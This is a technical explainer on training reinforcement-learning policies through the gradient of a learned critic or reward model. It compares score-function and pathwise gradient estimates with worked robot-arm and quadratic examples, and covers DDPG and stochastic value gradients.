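# Training policies by gradients through a critic or differentiable reward model

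## What does it mean to train a policy through a critic or reward model?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, receives a score for how well the action went, and training adjusts it so that later actions score higher. In many systems, a second neural network, called a critic or reward model, has learned to predict the score because the real outcome lies in the future or depends on people's judgement. Training can use only the predicted score for each action the first model tried. Training "through" a critic or reward model also uses the second network's derivatives, which software can compute. They show how the score would change if the action changed slightly, so training can adjust the first model in the direction that raises the score.

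### The terms, on a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm with a single joint has to swing to an angle of 0.3 radians. The state is the information the controller has at a given moment, here the joint's angle and speed. The action is the torque that the motor applies. The policy, or actor, is the network that maps states to actions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines it as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. The arm's policy might output a distribution with a centre of 2 newton-metres and a spread of 0.4, from which the controller draws a torque. The motor applies that torque, the arm reaches a new state, and the controller receives a reward, which is a single number for that step. The return is the sum of all rewards from that step on, usually with a discount that shrinks the later ones. The goal of training is to raise the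 expected return.

A reward has to be measurable, but it need not be differentiable. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) gives the example of a program's running time, which can be measured but not written as a formula because it depends on the hardware. Such a reward provides no gradient to follow, but a learned evaluator, such as a critic or a reward model, does. A critic predicts the return from a state, or from a state and an action. A reward model scores a finished output, and engineers usually fit it to human preferences. For the arm, people might watch pairs of swings and pick the smoother one, and the reward model would learn to score the preferred swing higher.

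Backpropagation computes slopes in a neural network. It applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output backwards, to find how much the output would change for a small change in each weight. The backward pass can also continue to the network's inputs. If one of those inputs is a torque, this gives the slope of the score with respect to torque.

### One evaluator, two uses

For simplicity, suppose the swing takes a single step, each newton-metre of torque moves the joint by 0.1 radians, and the reward is minus the squared miss. The reward for a torque u is then −(0.1u − 0.3)², which is highest at u = 3. The policy is currently centred on u = 2.

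On the first route the policy draws some torques and each gets a grade. Say it draws 1.6 and 2.4. They earn −0.0196 and −0.0036, which puts the first 0.008 below their average and the second 0.008 above it. Training makes torques near 2.4 more likely and torques near 1.6 less likely, and the centre drifts upward. The calculation needs no account of why 2.4 did better, and no estimate of what 2.5 would have earned. Jaeger and Geiger describe the idea as up-weighting actions in proportion to their reward; because probabilities must sum to one, raising some lowers the rest. The usual name for this is the score-function gradient. ("Score" is a term from statistics here and has nothing to do with the grade.)

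The second route needs an evaluator that takes the torque as an input. With the exact reward above, the slope at a torque of 2 is 0.02 per newton-metre, so slightly more torque would raise the reward. The backward pass continues from the evaluator into the policy to compute how each weight affects the torque, and training then changes the weights to increase the torque. The resulting gradient with respect to the weights is called the pathwise gradient, and the slope of a critic's output with respect to the action is called the action gradient. This method needs only one torque, with no second one for comparison, and the motor need not have applied it. Repeated steps move the policy's torque from 2 to 3, where the slope is zero, even if the arm never tried a torque above 2.4.

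If a controller had only five possible actions, the critic could rate each one and the controller could take the best. Torque is continuous, though, and as Jaeger and Geiger point out, one can evaluate the critic at only finitely many points. So practitioners train a policy network to output the best action directly, using the critic's gradient to adjust the network toward actions with higher ratings. This finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one.

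Jaeger and Geiger show that each route has a special case in supervised learning. If the task is to label images and the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for any other, the first route leads to the cross-entropy loss used to train most image classifiers. If the right torque for every state is already known and the reward is minus the squared distance from it, the second route is ordinary regression.

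### A formula, a reward model or a critic

The slope can come from three different things, and they go wrong in different ways.

The safest option is a known reward formula. If the formula is differentiable, it doesn't have to be learned and its slope is exact. But most rewards depend on what the action does to the world, so the slope has to pass through the physics as well. In the example above, the physics was the factor 0.1. For a real machine, it is a differentiable simulator. *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) argues for such simulators because accurate critics are hard to learn and a poor one can mislead the actor. However, *Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) explains that the gradient gets noisier as the simulated sequence grows, and can explode or vanish. Methods such as SVG and SHAC therefore still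 use a learned critic in place of the rest of the sequence.

A reward model is a network fitted to judgements, so its gradient is only as good as the fit. Lambert describes the standard set-up for language models, in which the reward model replaces the environment's reward and each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score. The reward model therefore doesn't have to predict future rewards, and its errors are about the output it is scoring, such as rating a swing as smooth when people would call it jerky.

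A critic has to account for the future too. The torque at this instant affects how fast the arm is moving half a second later and whether it overshoots, and the critic includes all of that in one predicted number. Jaeger and Geiger stress that this prediction holds only for the policy the critic was fitted to, because future rewards depend on future actions. Once training changes the policy, the critic is somewhat out of date until it is trained further.

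### Which methods use the slope

Robotics uses both score-function and pathwise methods. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, call PPO (proximal policy optimization, a score-function method) the de facto standard for controllers that learn in simulation and then run on real machines. Their tuned versions of two pathwise methods, SAC and TD3, learned full-body humanoid walking in 15 minutes on one graphics card, much faster than PPO in elapsed time. TD3 is a descendant of DDPG, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives its full name as Twin Delayed DDPG.

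*LocoMuJoCo* (2026) reports the opposite order. On a simulated humanoid imitating 13 recorded movements, with 65 training runs per algorithm, PPO reached a return of about 1,530, SAC about 1,260 and TD3 about 1,080. The benchmark's default recipe now uses PPO. Both findings can be true because the experiments differed. *LocoMuJoCo* ran all three algorithms from the same hyperparameter file, while Seo and colleagues tuned SAC extensively, after a simpler version had proved unstable, and measured wall-clock time. Together, the results suggest that pathwise methods are fast when they are carefully tuned.

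Image-generation methods also differ in whether they use the reward model's gradient or only its scores. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it in steps. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) computes the gradient of a learned reward model with respect to the picture and passes it back through those steps into the generator. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) also uses learned reward models, one for visual quality and one for fit to the prompt, but takes only their scores on groups of sampled pictures. A differentiable reward model can therefore be used either way. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DDPO, an earlier score-function method for diffusion models, works with any reward, differentiable or not, but needs more samples than reward-gradient methods do.

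The policy-gradient algorithms for language models that Lambert compares all weight the log-probabilities of sampled text, and none differentiates the reward model with respect to that text.

Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a world model (a simulator that predicts the next state and reward), is harder to place. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how these agents train their actor and critic on trajectories imagined inside the model. *DiffDreamer* (2026), on agile quadrotor flight, presents a simplified form of the actor's update in which the gradient flows back through the imagined trajectory. By contrast, Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), raises or lowers each action's probability using only the sign of its advantage, which is how much better or worse the action did than the critic predicted.

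| Method | What is scored | Whether the evaluator's slope is used | Where it is used today |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | A sampled action, by the return that followed, usually minus a baseline | No | Language models, in variants such as RLOO and CISPO (Lambert) |
| PPO | A sampled action, by how far its return beat the critic's prediction | No | Robots trained in simulation (Seo and colleagues); language models (Lambert) |
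| GRPO | Each of several outputs for one prompt, relative to the group's average | No | Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 (Lambert); image generators (*JoyAI-Image*) |
| DDPG | The policy's own action, by a critic | Yes | Humanoid robots, through its successor TD3 (Seo and colleagues) |
| SAC | An action drawn from the policy, by a critic, with a bonus for randomness | Yes | Humanoid robots (Seo and colleagues) |
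| Reward backpropagation | A generated image, by a reward model | Yes | Text-to-image models (Jin and colleagues) |
| Dreamer | An imagined trajectory, by predicted rewards and a critic | Depends on the version | Quadrotor control (*DiffDreamer*); Minecraft, without the slope (Hafner and colleagues) |

### PPO has a critic and does not train through it

PPO has an actor and a critic, but it belongs with REINFORCE in the table because its critic takes only the state as input. For the arm, the critic would predict something like −0.0116, the typical result from this starting position, and training would subtract that prediction from each torque's actual result. Since torque is not an input, the critic has no slope with respect to it.

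The software also blocks the other path. In Lambert's sample code, a "detach" operation turns the advantage into a plain number before it enters the policy's loss, so backpropagation stops there. PPO's critic therefore affects how strongly training reinforces a torque the arm tried, but gives no direction towards untried torques.

This limits the damage a bad critic can do, though not completely. Lambert shows that subtracting any quantity that depends only on the state leaves the expected update unchanged, so a critic that is 0.01 too high for every torque adds noise at worst. PPO implementations commonly also build the advantage partly from the critic's prediction for the next state. An error in that prediction can affect particular actions, since different torques lead to different next states, but it still enters as a number attached to a sample. GRPO replaces the critic with the group's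 average, which also saves the memory that an extra copy of a language model would take up.

### Does following the slope lead to the errors?

A policy that follows an evaluator's gradient needs the evaluator to be accurate where the policy is heading, which may be outside the data. Suppose the arm has only tried torques between 1 and 2.5, a range over which the reward rises steadily. A crude critic might fit a straight line through the two ends of that range, with a slope of 0.025, close to the true slope of 0.02 at the policy's current torque. Because the line keeps rising, the policy increases the torque past 3, the real optimum. At a torque of 5, the critic predicts a reward of +0.06, which no swing can earn. The real reward is −0.04, a penalty four times as large as the one at the start. The actor's update would not reveal the error. To correct it, the arm would have to try the larger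 torques and the critic would have to learn from the results.

A score-function method on the same arm would have stopped near 3 because it would have received real rewards as the torque increased. If a learned reward model scores the samples instead, a sampled torque of 5 gets the same false +0.06, and training reinforces it. It is then an open question whether a policy that follows the model's gradient reaches torques the model overrates sooner, or reaches worse ones, than a policy that has to find them by sampling.

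Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, illustrate this dependence on the evaluator's accuracy with a small test. They moved probability distributions uphill on a known two-dimensional function in four ways: by weighting samples, and by following the slope of the true function, of an accurate learned copy and of an inaccurate one. Following a slope produced much less random variation than weighting samples, even with the inaccurate copy, so a smooth training run is not evidence that the evaluator is right. They conclude that the pathwise method, which follows the slope, needs either the true gradient or a strong learned model.

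Another reason for suspicion is that following a network's gradient with respect to its input is the standard way to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. A pathwise update does much the same to a critic or reward model at every training step, and the policy's weights store the result. Does following the gradient of an imperfect evaluator lead a policy to that evaluator's errors, and does it do so more than grading samples would?

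## How do score-function and pathwise gradient estimates differ?

The score-function and pathwise methods both use samples to estimate the gradient of a random policy's average score, taken over its possible actions, with respect to the policy's parameters. Training uses this gradient to improve the policy. When the score is a smooth function of the action, the two estimates have the same average, but their noise can differ by a factor of thousands.

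Let x be the action, p(x; θ) the probability distribution from which the policy draws it, θ the policy's parameters and f(x) the score. The objective is the expected score:

F(θ) = E[f(x)] = ∫ p(x; θ) f(x) dx

Below, ∇ means the derivative with respect to θ. The difficulty is that θ appears in the distribution but not in f. Once the policy has drawn x = 1.6, the score f(1.6) is a number with no θ to differentiate.

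### The score-function estimate

One solution is to differentiate the probabilities. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, begin by moving the derivative inside the integral:

∇F(θ) = ∫ f(x) ∇p(x; θ) dx

Sampling can't estimate this directly, because ∇p is not a probability distribution. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so p ∇log p can replace ∇p:

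∇F(θ) = ∫ p(x; θ) f(x) ∇log p(x; θ) dx = E[f(x) ∇log p(x; θ)]

The score-function estimate is computed by sampling actions from the policy, multiplying the critic or reward-model output for each action by ∇log p, and averaging the results. Here p is the action's probability density under the policy, and the name comes from statistics, where ∇log p is called the score function. For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the component of ∇log p for the mean is (x − μ)/σ², where x is the action. An action above the mean with a high output therefore contributes to raising the mean.

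The score-function formula doesn't contain the derivative of f, so f may have jumps or be a measurement with no formula, and x may be discrete, like a word. But p must be differentiable in θ, and the integrals must behave well enough to allow the swap in the first step, which Mohamed and colleagues say is usually true in machine learning. The range of possible actions also must not depend on θ. They give the example of x drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, with f(x) = x. The mean is θ/2, so the true gradient is ½, but the score-function formula gives −½ because it includes the fall in density as the range widens and omits the new actions at the edge.

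Because probabilities always sum to one, ∇log p averages to zero. Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from every score therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and a well-chosen baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

*Bayesian Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Ghavamzadeh, Engel and Valko, 2016) traces the score-function method to the 1960s, and Mohamed and colleagues list the design of stable nuclear reactors among its early uses. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) applied it to neural networks under the name REINFORCE and proved that, with one learning rate for all weights, the average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward. Williams describes the method as measuring a correlation between variations in a unit's output and variations in reward. It doesn't use any knowledge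 of how the output affects the reward.

### The pathwise estimate

The pathwise estimate uses that knowledge. It begins by rewriting the random draw. A Gaussian action can be generated as x = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise that does not depend on the policy. More generally, x = g(ε, θ) for some differentiable function g. The objective becomes

F(θ) = E[f(g(ε, θ))]

where the average is now over ε. Since θ has moved out of the distribution and into the function, the derivative can go inside the average, and the chain rule gives

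∇F(θ) = E[f′(x) ∇g(ε, θ)]

For the mean of a Gaussian, ∇g is 1, so the estimate from one sample is the slope of the score at the sampled action. For the standard deviation, the estimate is that slope times ε.

This rewriting became widely known as the reparameterization trick after Kingma and Welling (2013) used it to train generative models in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. They had judged the score-function estimate too noisy for their purposes. They list three ways to find a suitable g. For a distribution with a location and a scale, such as the Gaussian, g can scale and shift a sample from the standard version. For a distribution with a tractable inverse cumulative distribution function, g can apply that function to uniform noise. Other distributions can be built from simpler ones. For example, a log-normal variable is the exponential of a Gaussian one.

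Williams had already described the Gaussian case in 1992, as backpropagation through a random number generator, and had also seen that the method fails for discrete outputs. If a unit outputs only 0 or 1, the derivative of the expected value of f with respect to the probability of outputting 1 is f(1) − f(0). The slopes of f at those two points may be unrelated to that difference. Discrete actions therefore need either the score-function estimate or a continuous approximation.

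The pathwise estimate also places a condition on f. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) states that f(g(ε, θ)) must be continuous in θ for every fixed ε. Kinks are allowed, so neural networks with piecewise-linear units qualify. The pathwise estimate works for the uniform action, where the score-function formula failed because the edge of the range moves with θ. If we write the action as x = θu, with u uniform between 0 and 1, the derivative with respect to θ is u, which averages to the correct ½.

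Schulman and colleagues also show that one system can combine both estimates, using score-function terms for its sampling steps and ordinary backpropagation for its deterministic steps. Standard software can compute the combined gradient by differentiating a substitute loss in which each sampled score is treated as a constant and multiplied by a log-probability.

### One gradient, three levels of noise

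Suppose a policy draws x from a Gaussian with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is f(x) = −(x − 2)², which is highest at x = 2. The expected score is −(μ − 2)² − 1. At μ = 0, it equals −5 and its derivative with respect to μ is 4. Each of the three estimates below has an expected value of 4.

| Estimate | Value from one sample | Variance | Samples for a standard error of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
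| Score function, no baseline | −(x − 2)² · x | 87 | 544 |
| Score function, mean score as baseline | (5 − (x − 2)²) · x | 42 | 263 |
| Pathwise | 4 − 2x | 4 | 25 |

Without a baseline, every score is negative, so every sample pushes the mean away from itself. Half of the samples, those above 0, push it the wrong way. The average push is still in the right direction because samples below 0 score much worse and push harder. About 9% of samples push the wrong way with the mean score as a baseline, and about 2% do with the pathwise estimate.

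The mean score is a convenient baseline but, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out, generally not the best constant. Here the best constant is −7, which lowers the variance from 42 to 38, still far above 4.

### Why the gap grows with dimension

An action can have many coordinates, such as the dozens of joints in a humanoid robot or the many thousands of pixels in an image. Suppose it has 100, each drawn and scored as in the example, and f is the sum of the 100 scores. The gradient for the first coordinate's mean is still 4, and the pathwise estimate of it still has a variance of 4, because the slope with respect to the first coordinate doesn't depend on the others. The score-function estimate multiplies the total score by the first coordinate's ∇log p, so random variation in the other 99 scores adds to its variance. That variance is 1,824 with the mean total score as a baseline and about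 254,000 without one.

Schulman and colleagues say that the variance often rises linearly with dimension, while Mohamed and colleagues derive growth with the square of the number of terms when the score is a sum. Both rates appear in this example, where the variance grows quadratically without a baseline and linearly with one, because the baseline removes the part that comes from the size of the total score.

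Mohamed and colleagues trace part of the problem to the ratio between a sample's probability under slightly shifted parameters and its probability under the current ones. In high dimensions, this ratio is a product of many factors. Its average is always one, but its typical value shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, so a few rare samples with large ratios account for the average.

The variance of the pathwise estimate depends on how rough f is. For a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 1, the variance is at most L², whatever the dimension, where L is the steepest slope of f (its Lipschitz constant). On a very rough function, the pathwise estimate can therefore have higher variance than the score-function estimate. Mohamed and colleagues demonstrate this with cos(kx), which oscillates faster as k rises. With a standard deviation of 1, the pathwise variance approaches k²/2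 for large k, while the score-function variance settles near ½. They also warn that f is often learned in machine learning, so its roughness, and with it the better choice of estimator, can change during training. This warning applies directly to critics and reward models.

### The same average, unless the score jumps

For a Gaussian policy, the equality of the two averages takes one line to prove. Raising the mean slides the whole density sideways, so ∂p/∂μ = −∂p/∂x. Integration by parts then gives

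∫ f(x) (∂p/∂μ) dx = −∫ f(x) (∂p/∂x) dx = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx

The left side is the average of the score-function estimate and the right side is the average of the pathwise one.

The choice of estimator does not change the objective. Suppose two copies of a policy train against the same smooth reward model, one with each estimator. With enough samples per step, both receive the same update, including any push toward behavior the model overrates. If pathwise training does exploit evaluators more, the cause must be something else that tends to accompany it, such as less noisy updates, a less random policy, or a learned evaluator in place of measured reward.

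Integration by parts leaves an extra term wherever f jumps, equal to the height of the jump times the density there, and the pathwise estimate misses it. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* with a step function, where f(x) is 1 if x is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. If x is drawn from a standard Gaussian, raising the mean increases the expected value of f at a rate of 0.40. But the step is flat on both sides, so the slope at every sample is zero and the pathwise estimate is always 0, with no variance. The score-function estimate is noisy but correct on average.

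In robotics such jumps come from contact, for instance when a thrown ball either clears a wall or hits it. Many simulators replace the jump with a steep ramp, which makes the pathwise estimate unbiased in theory but may not help in practice. If the ramp is 0.001 wide, its slope is 1,000, but only about 4 samples in 10,000 land on it. A batch of 100 samples misses the ramp 96% of the time, and the gradient estimate is then again zero with no variance. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. They find that it harms optimization less by slowing convergence than by leading it to a different solution.

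It also undermines a natural way of combining the two estimates, giving more weight to the less variable one. In the quadratic example, the pathwise estimate would get a weight of 42/(42 + 4), about 0.91. If the two came from separate samples, the mixture would have a variance of 3.7, slightly lower than the pathwise estimate's 4. On the step, the same rule puts all the weight on the pathwise estimate, which is wrong there. Suh and colleagues therefore limit the pathwise weight when the two estimates disagree too much.

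Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) found in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* that this safeguard needs tuning for each task, because the score-function estimate it relies on is so noisy. They propose a different check. If scores vary a lot between samples, the slopes should vary too, by an amount that a quadratic approximation predicts. For the quadratic above, the strictest form of the check predicts a slope variance of 4, which is the true value. For the step, it predicts 0.5 but the observed variance is 0, so the method discards the pathwise estimate.

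Their second result suggests the problem is less serious, at least in robotics. On standard robot-control tasks with differentiable simulators, weighting by variance at each time step gave strong results without checking for jumps. They conclude that noise was the main obstacle in those tasks and that empirical bias had little effect.

Neural-network critics and reward models are normally continuous, even where the real reward jumps, so the pathwise estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the network's expected score. However, the network's slope may not resemble the slope of the real reward.

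### An accurate score can have a badly wrong slope

Suppose a reward model has learned the quadratic score almost perfectly, with only a small ripple left over:

f̂(x) = −(x − 2)² + 0.01 sin(100x)

The predicted score is never off by more than 0.01, so testing the model's scores would hardly reveal the ripple. But the error in the predicted score's slope is cos(100x), which reaches 1 at x = 0, a quarter of the true slope there.

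A deterministic policy always outputs its mean, so its gradient includes the full slope error. If it starts at 0 and climbs f̂ in small enough steps, it gets stuck at about 1.54, on the first ripple steep enough to cancel the true slope. The true score there is −0.22, compared with 0 at the optimum, a shortfall about twenty times the evaluator's error of 0.01.

Randomness in the policy removes nearly all of this slope error. If the policy draws actions with a standard deviation σ of 0.05, most of the actions are spread over more than one ripple, and the positive and negative errors nearly cancel. For a ripple sin(kx), Gaussian noise multiplies the expected slope error by exp(−k²σ²/2), which here is exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. This holds for both the score-function and pathwise estimates because their averages are equal.

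The ripple still affects single pathwise samples, raising their variance at μ = 0 from 0.01 to 0.51. The score-function estimate, with the mean score as a baseline, has a variance of about 32 at this noise level, and the ripple accounts for only 0.02 of it. If the ripple were ten times as high, the pathwise estimate would have the higher variance, at about 50 compared with about 34 for the score-function estimate.

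Smoothing removes less of a broader error. With an error of 0.01 sin(20x), the slope error is at most 0.2, and the same noise reduces that maximum only to 0.12. An evaluator error of at most 0.01, whatever its shape, can shift the expected gradient by no more than 0.01 × 0.8/0.05 = 0.16. This bound follows from the score-function formula, where 0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian draw and 0.05 is σ. The bound is proportional to 1/σ, so it grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic.

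Schulman and colleagues note that the pathwise estimate still works at that limit, where the policy is deterministic, but the score-function estimate does not because it has to compare different actions. The score-function estimate divides by σ², so small differences between actions count for more as σ shrinks. In the example without the ripple, its variance at σ = 0.05 with no baseline is about 6,500.

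Jeong and Hong (2026), in *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, prove a related result for policies that decide when to stop, as in exercising a financial option. As the probability of stopping at some step approaches zero, the average squared size of the score-function estimate can grow without limit, while that of their pathwise estimate stays bounded. With the common sigmoid policies, however, the derivatives shrink together with the probability, so both estimates go to zero as the policy becomes deterministic. Their pathwise method differentiates the stopping probabilities and uses no learned evaluator.

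Score-function training requires randomness, so it always smooths the evaluator to some degree. Pathwise training can run without randomness, in which case nothing averages out the fine errors in the evaluator's slope.

### Measured reward or a learned surrogate

The score-function estimate can use returns measured on the robot arm. The pathwise estimate needs f′(x), which sensors don't measure, so engineers without a differentiable reward and simulator have to differentiate a learned surrogate f̂, such as a critic.

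The pathwise estimate computed through the surrogate f̂ is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of E[f̂], which generally differs from the gradient of E[f]. Drawing more samples from the policy does not reduce this difference, but using a better surrogate does. When the score-function estimate uses measured reward, more samples bring it closer to the gradient of E[f].

The quadratic example shows roughly when each estimate is preferable. Suppose the surrogate's average slope is wrong by 1. With N samples, the expected squared error is about 1 + 4/N for the pathwise estimate and 42/N for the score-function estimate with measured reward and a baseline. These errors are equal at N = 38. The biased surrogate gives the more accurate gradient with fewer samples, and measured reward does with more. Each measured reward also requires a real or simulated trial, while querying a surrogate needs only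 computation. In higher dimensions the crossover occurs at a much larger N, which helps explain why practitioners accept a learned critic's errors.

When a reward model scores the samples, as in most training of language models on human preferences, the score-function method loses this advantage because its estimate also converges to the gradient of the learned score.

A small test by Voelcker and colleagues, from the paper that introduces the pathwise algorithm REPPO, shows the trade-off. Four Gaussians climbed the six-hump camel function, a standard optimization benchmark with several local optima. One used score-function gradients and three used pathwise gradients, with five samples per step for each. The surrogates were networks with three layers of 16 units. The inaccurate one learned from 32 points and the accurate one from 1,024. With these settings, the score-function run was noisier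 than the three pathwise runs and could fail to improve at all.

Some of that contrast comes from the set-up. Voelcker and colleagues chose a step size at which the pathwise method with the true gradient learned reliably. They report that smaller steps also made the score-function method more reliable but required much more computation. Subtracting a running average of the scores significantly reduced the score-function method's variance, though a larger step or fewer samples could still easily destabilize the method. The test is therefore good evidence that pathwise updates tolerate a wider range of settings.

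It is much weaker evidence that an inaccurate surrogate is safe to follow. All the runs started close to the global optimum, because the test was about smoothness, not escaping local optima. A policy that starts there has little opportunity to reach a distant point that the surrogate overrates.

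## How do DDPG and SAC train an actor through a critic?

DDPG and SAC both train an actor using the gradient of a learned critic, Q(s, a), which predicts the return for taking action a in state s. Each algorithm alternates between improving the critic's predictions and shifting the actor toward actions with higher predicted returns. DDPG's actor outputs one action per state, while SAC's outputs a distribution over actions.

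### The deterministic policy gradient theorem

Let μ(s) be the action that a deterministic actor with weights θ outputs in state s, and let J be its expected return. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that

∇J = E[∇μ(s) · ∇ₐQ(s, a)], evaluated at a = μ(s)

Here Q is the policy's true value function, and the average is over the states the policy visits, with later states discounted. The formula applies the chain rule. ∇μ(s) measures how each of the policy's weights changes the action, ∇ₐQ measures how the action changes the return, and their product measures how each weight changes the return.

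Suppose the robot arm's controller has a single weight k, and its torque is k times the remaining angle. With 0.3 radians remaining, raising k by one adds 0.3 newton-metres. If the slope of Q with respect to torque is 0.02 per newton-metre in this state, the state contributes 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 to the gradient. With 0.1 radians remaining and a slope of 0.01, the contribution is 0.001. If the arm visits both states equally often, the gradient for k is the average, 0.0035.

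The theorem needs a proof because changing the weights also changes which states the arm visits. The value of a state is V(s) = Q(s, μ(s)), and differentiating it gives

∇V(s) = ∇μ(s) · ∇ₐQ(s, a) + γE[∇V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount. The first term is the effect of changing this action alone, and the second is the effect of changing all later ones. Substituting the same formula for ∇V(s′), and repeating, leaves a sum of first terms along the whole trajectory, which is the theorem. The change in visited states needs no term of its own because Q already includes everything that follows from an action. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) expands a similar recursion to derive the version for random policies.

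Silver and colleagues write that researchers had believed the deterministic policy gradient did not exist, or that computing it required a model of the environment. They also proved that it is the limit of the ordinary stochastic policy gradient as the policy's randomness goes to zero. In their test on a quadratic cost with 50 action dimensions, the deterministic method outperformed a stochastic actor-critic by several orders of magnitude. It also learned to hit a target with a simulated octopus arm with 20 action variables, and all ten runs found a good solution.

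### One training step of DDPG

Silver and colleagues used mostly simple, linear critics. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the method work with deep networks and called the result DDPG, for deep deterministic policy gradient. DDPG stores up to a million transitions in a replay buffer, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It also keeps slowly changing copies of the actor and critic, called target networks.

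At each time step, the arm applies the actor's torque plus random noise, and the transition goes into the buffer.

1. **Replay sample.** The algorithm draws 64 stored transitions at random. Suppose that in one of them the arm applied a torque of 1.6 in state s, received a reward of −0.020 and reached state s′.
2. **Critic target.** The target actor outputs a torque for s′, say 2.1, and the target critic rates it at −0.010. With a discount of 0.99, the target is y = −0.020 + 0.99 × (−0.010) ≈ −0.030.
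3. **Critic regression.** The critic currently predicts −0.025 for a torque of 1.6 in s. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between prediction and target, averaged over the batch.
4. **Actor ascent.** The current actor would apply a torque of 2.0 in s. Backpropagation finds the critic's slope at 2.0 and carries it into the actor, whose weights change to raise the critic's output. The critic's weights stay fixed in this step.
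5. **Target update.** Every weight in the target networks moves 0.1% of the way toward its current counterpart. At that rate, closing half of a gap takes about 700 steps.

Without target networks, the critic would learn from targets that change with each of its updates, and its values could diverge. Lillicrap and colleagues rated their policies on a scale where random actions score 0 and a planner with full access to the simulated physics scores 1. On a running task called cheetah, DDPG averaged 0.90 with target networks and −0.01 without them.

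DDPG's critics predicted returns accurately on simple tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. Their predictions were less accurate on harder tasks, but the learned policies were often still good. Results could vary a lot between runs. In a car-racing game, some runs learned to complete the circuit and others failed to learn a sensible policy.

DDPG's update would be approximate even if the critic were perfect. The buffer's states come from earlier, noisier versions of the policy, so the update averages over different states than the theorem requires. Silver and colleagues' formula for this case keeps the first term of the recursion above at each stored state and drops the second. They defend the approximation with an earlier argument that dropping such a term can preserve the local optima that training converges to.

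### The critic's slope at actions nobody tried

In the example, the arm tried a torque of 1.6, but the actor used the critic's slope at 2.0. The regression in step 3 pulls the critic toward one value at 1.6, and curves with very different slopes at 2.0 can pass through that point. The slope at 2.0 therefore depends on other data, mainly from torques that the arm tried in similar states, and on the network's tendency to interpolate smoothly. The noise that DDPG adds to its actions helps it explore and also provides data on nearby actions, from which the critic can learn the slope.

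The critic's target also depends on untried actions. In step 2, the target critic estimated the value of applying a torque of 2.1 in s′, although the arm may have applied a very different torque in that state. If that estimate is too high, the regression carries the error into the estimated value of the earlier action.

New trials tend to correct such errors, but training from a fixed dataset has none.

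### When a wrong critic still gives the right gradient

The theorem uses the true Q, but DDPG substitutes a learned one. Silver and colleagues warn that the resulting update may differ from the true gradient and may not even point in a direction that increases expected return. They also identify two conditions under which an approximate critic gives the exact gradient, and they call a critic that meets both compatible with the policy.

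1. At the policy's own action, the critic's slope is a linear function of the critic's weights w, and the features are the policy's derivatives: ∇ₐQ(s, a) = ∇μ(s)ᵀw.
2. The weights w minimize the mean squared error between the critic's slope and the true slope.

For the one-weight controller, ∇μ(s) is the angle still to go, so a compatible critic's slope must be w times that angle. The true slopes were 0.02 at 0.3 radians and 0.01 at 0.1 radians, which are not proportional to the angle, so no value of w matches both. The least-squares fit is w = 0.07, which gives slopes of 0.021 and 0.007. With these slopes, the average of angle times slope is the same 0.0035 as with the true ones. This is because least squares leaves errors whose average product with the features is zero, and here the features are the derivatives that multiply the slope in the policy's update.

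An ordinary deep critic meets neither condition. Its slope depends on its own layers, which have no built-in connection to the actor's derivatives. It is also trained to fit values rather than slopes, because sensors don't record the true slopes. Silver and colleagues trained even their compatible critics with standard value-learning methods, so those critics met only the first condition.

Their defence is that a smooth critic with accurate values will also have roughly accurate slopes. This depends heavily on the critic being smooth. In the earlier ripple example, a tiny value error came with a large slope error.

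Compatibility also has a drawback. The critics that Silver and colleagues construct are linear in the action, so their predictions go to plus or minus infinity for large actions. The gradient of such a critic gives the direction in which to adjust the torque, but not how far, because the critic has no peak. A deep critic can represent a peak but lacks the guarantee that compatibility provides.

### Stochastic value gradients

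DDPG's actor is deterministic, so it explores through random noise added to its actions, and engineers choose the size of that noise. Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients*, used reparameterization to move the noise inside the policy. The action becomes π(s, η), where η is independent noise, and the critic's gradient passes through π to all the policy's parameters, including those that set the spread of the actions.

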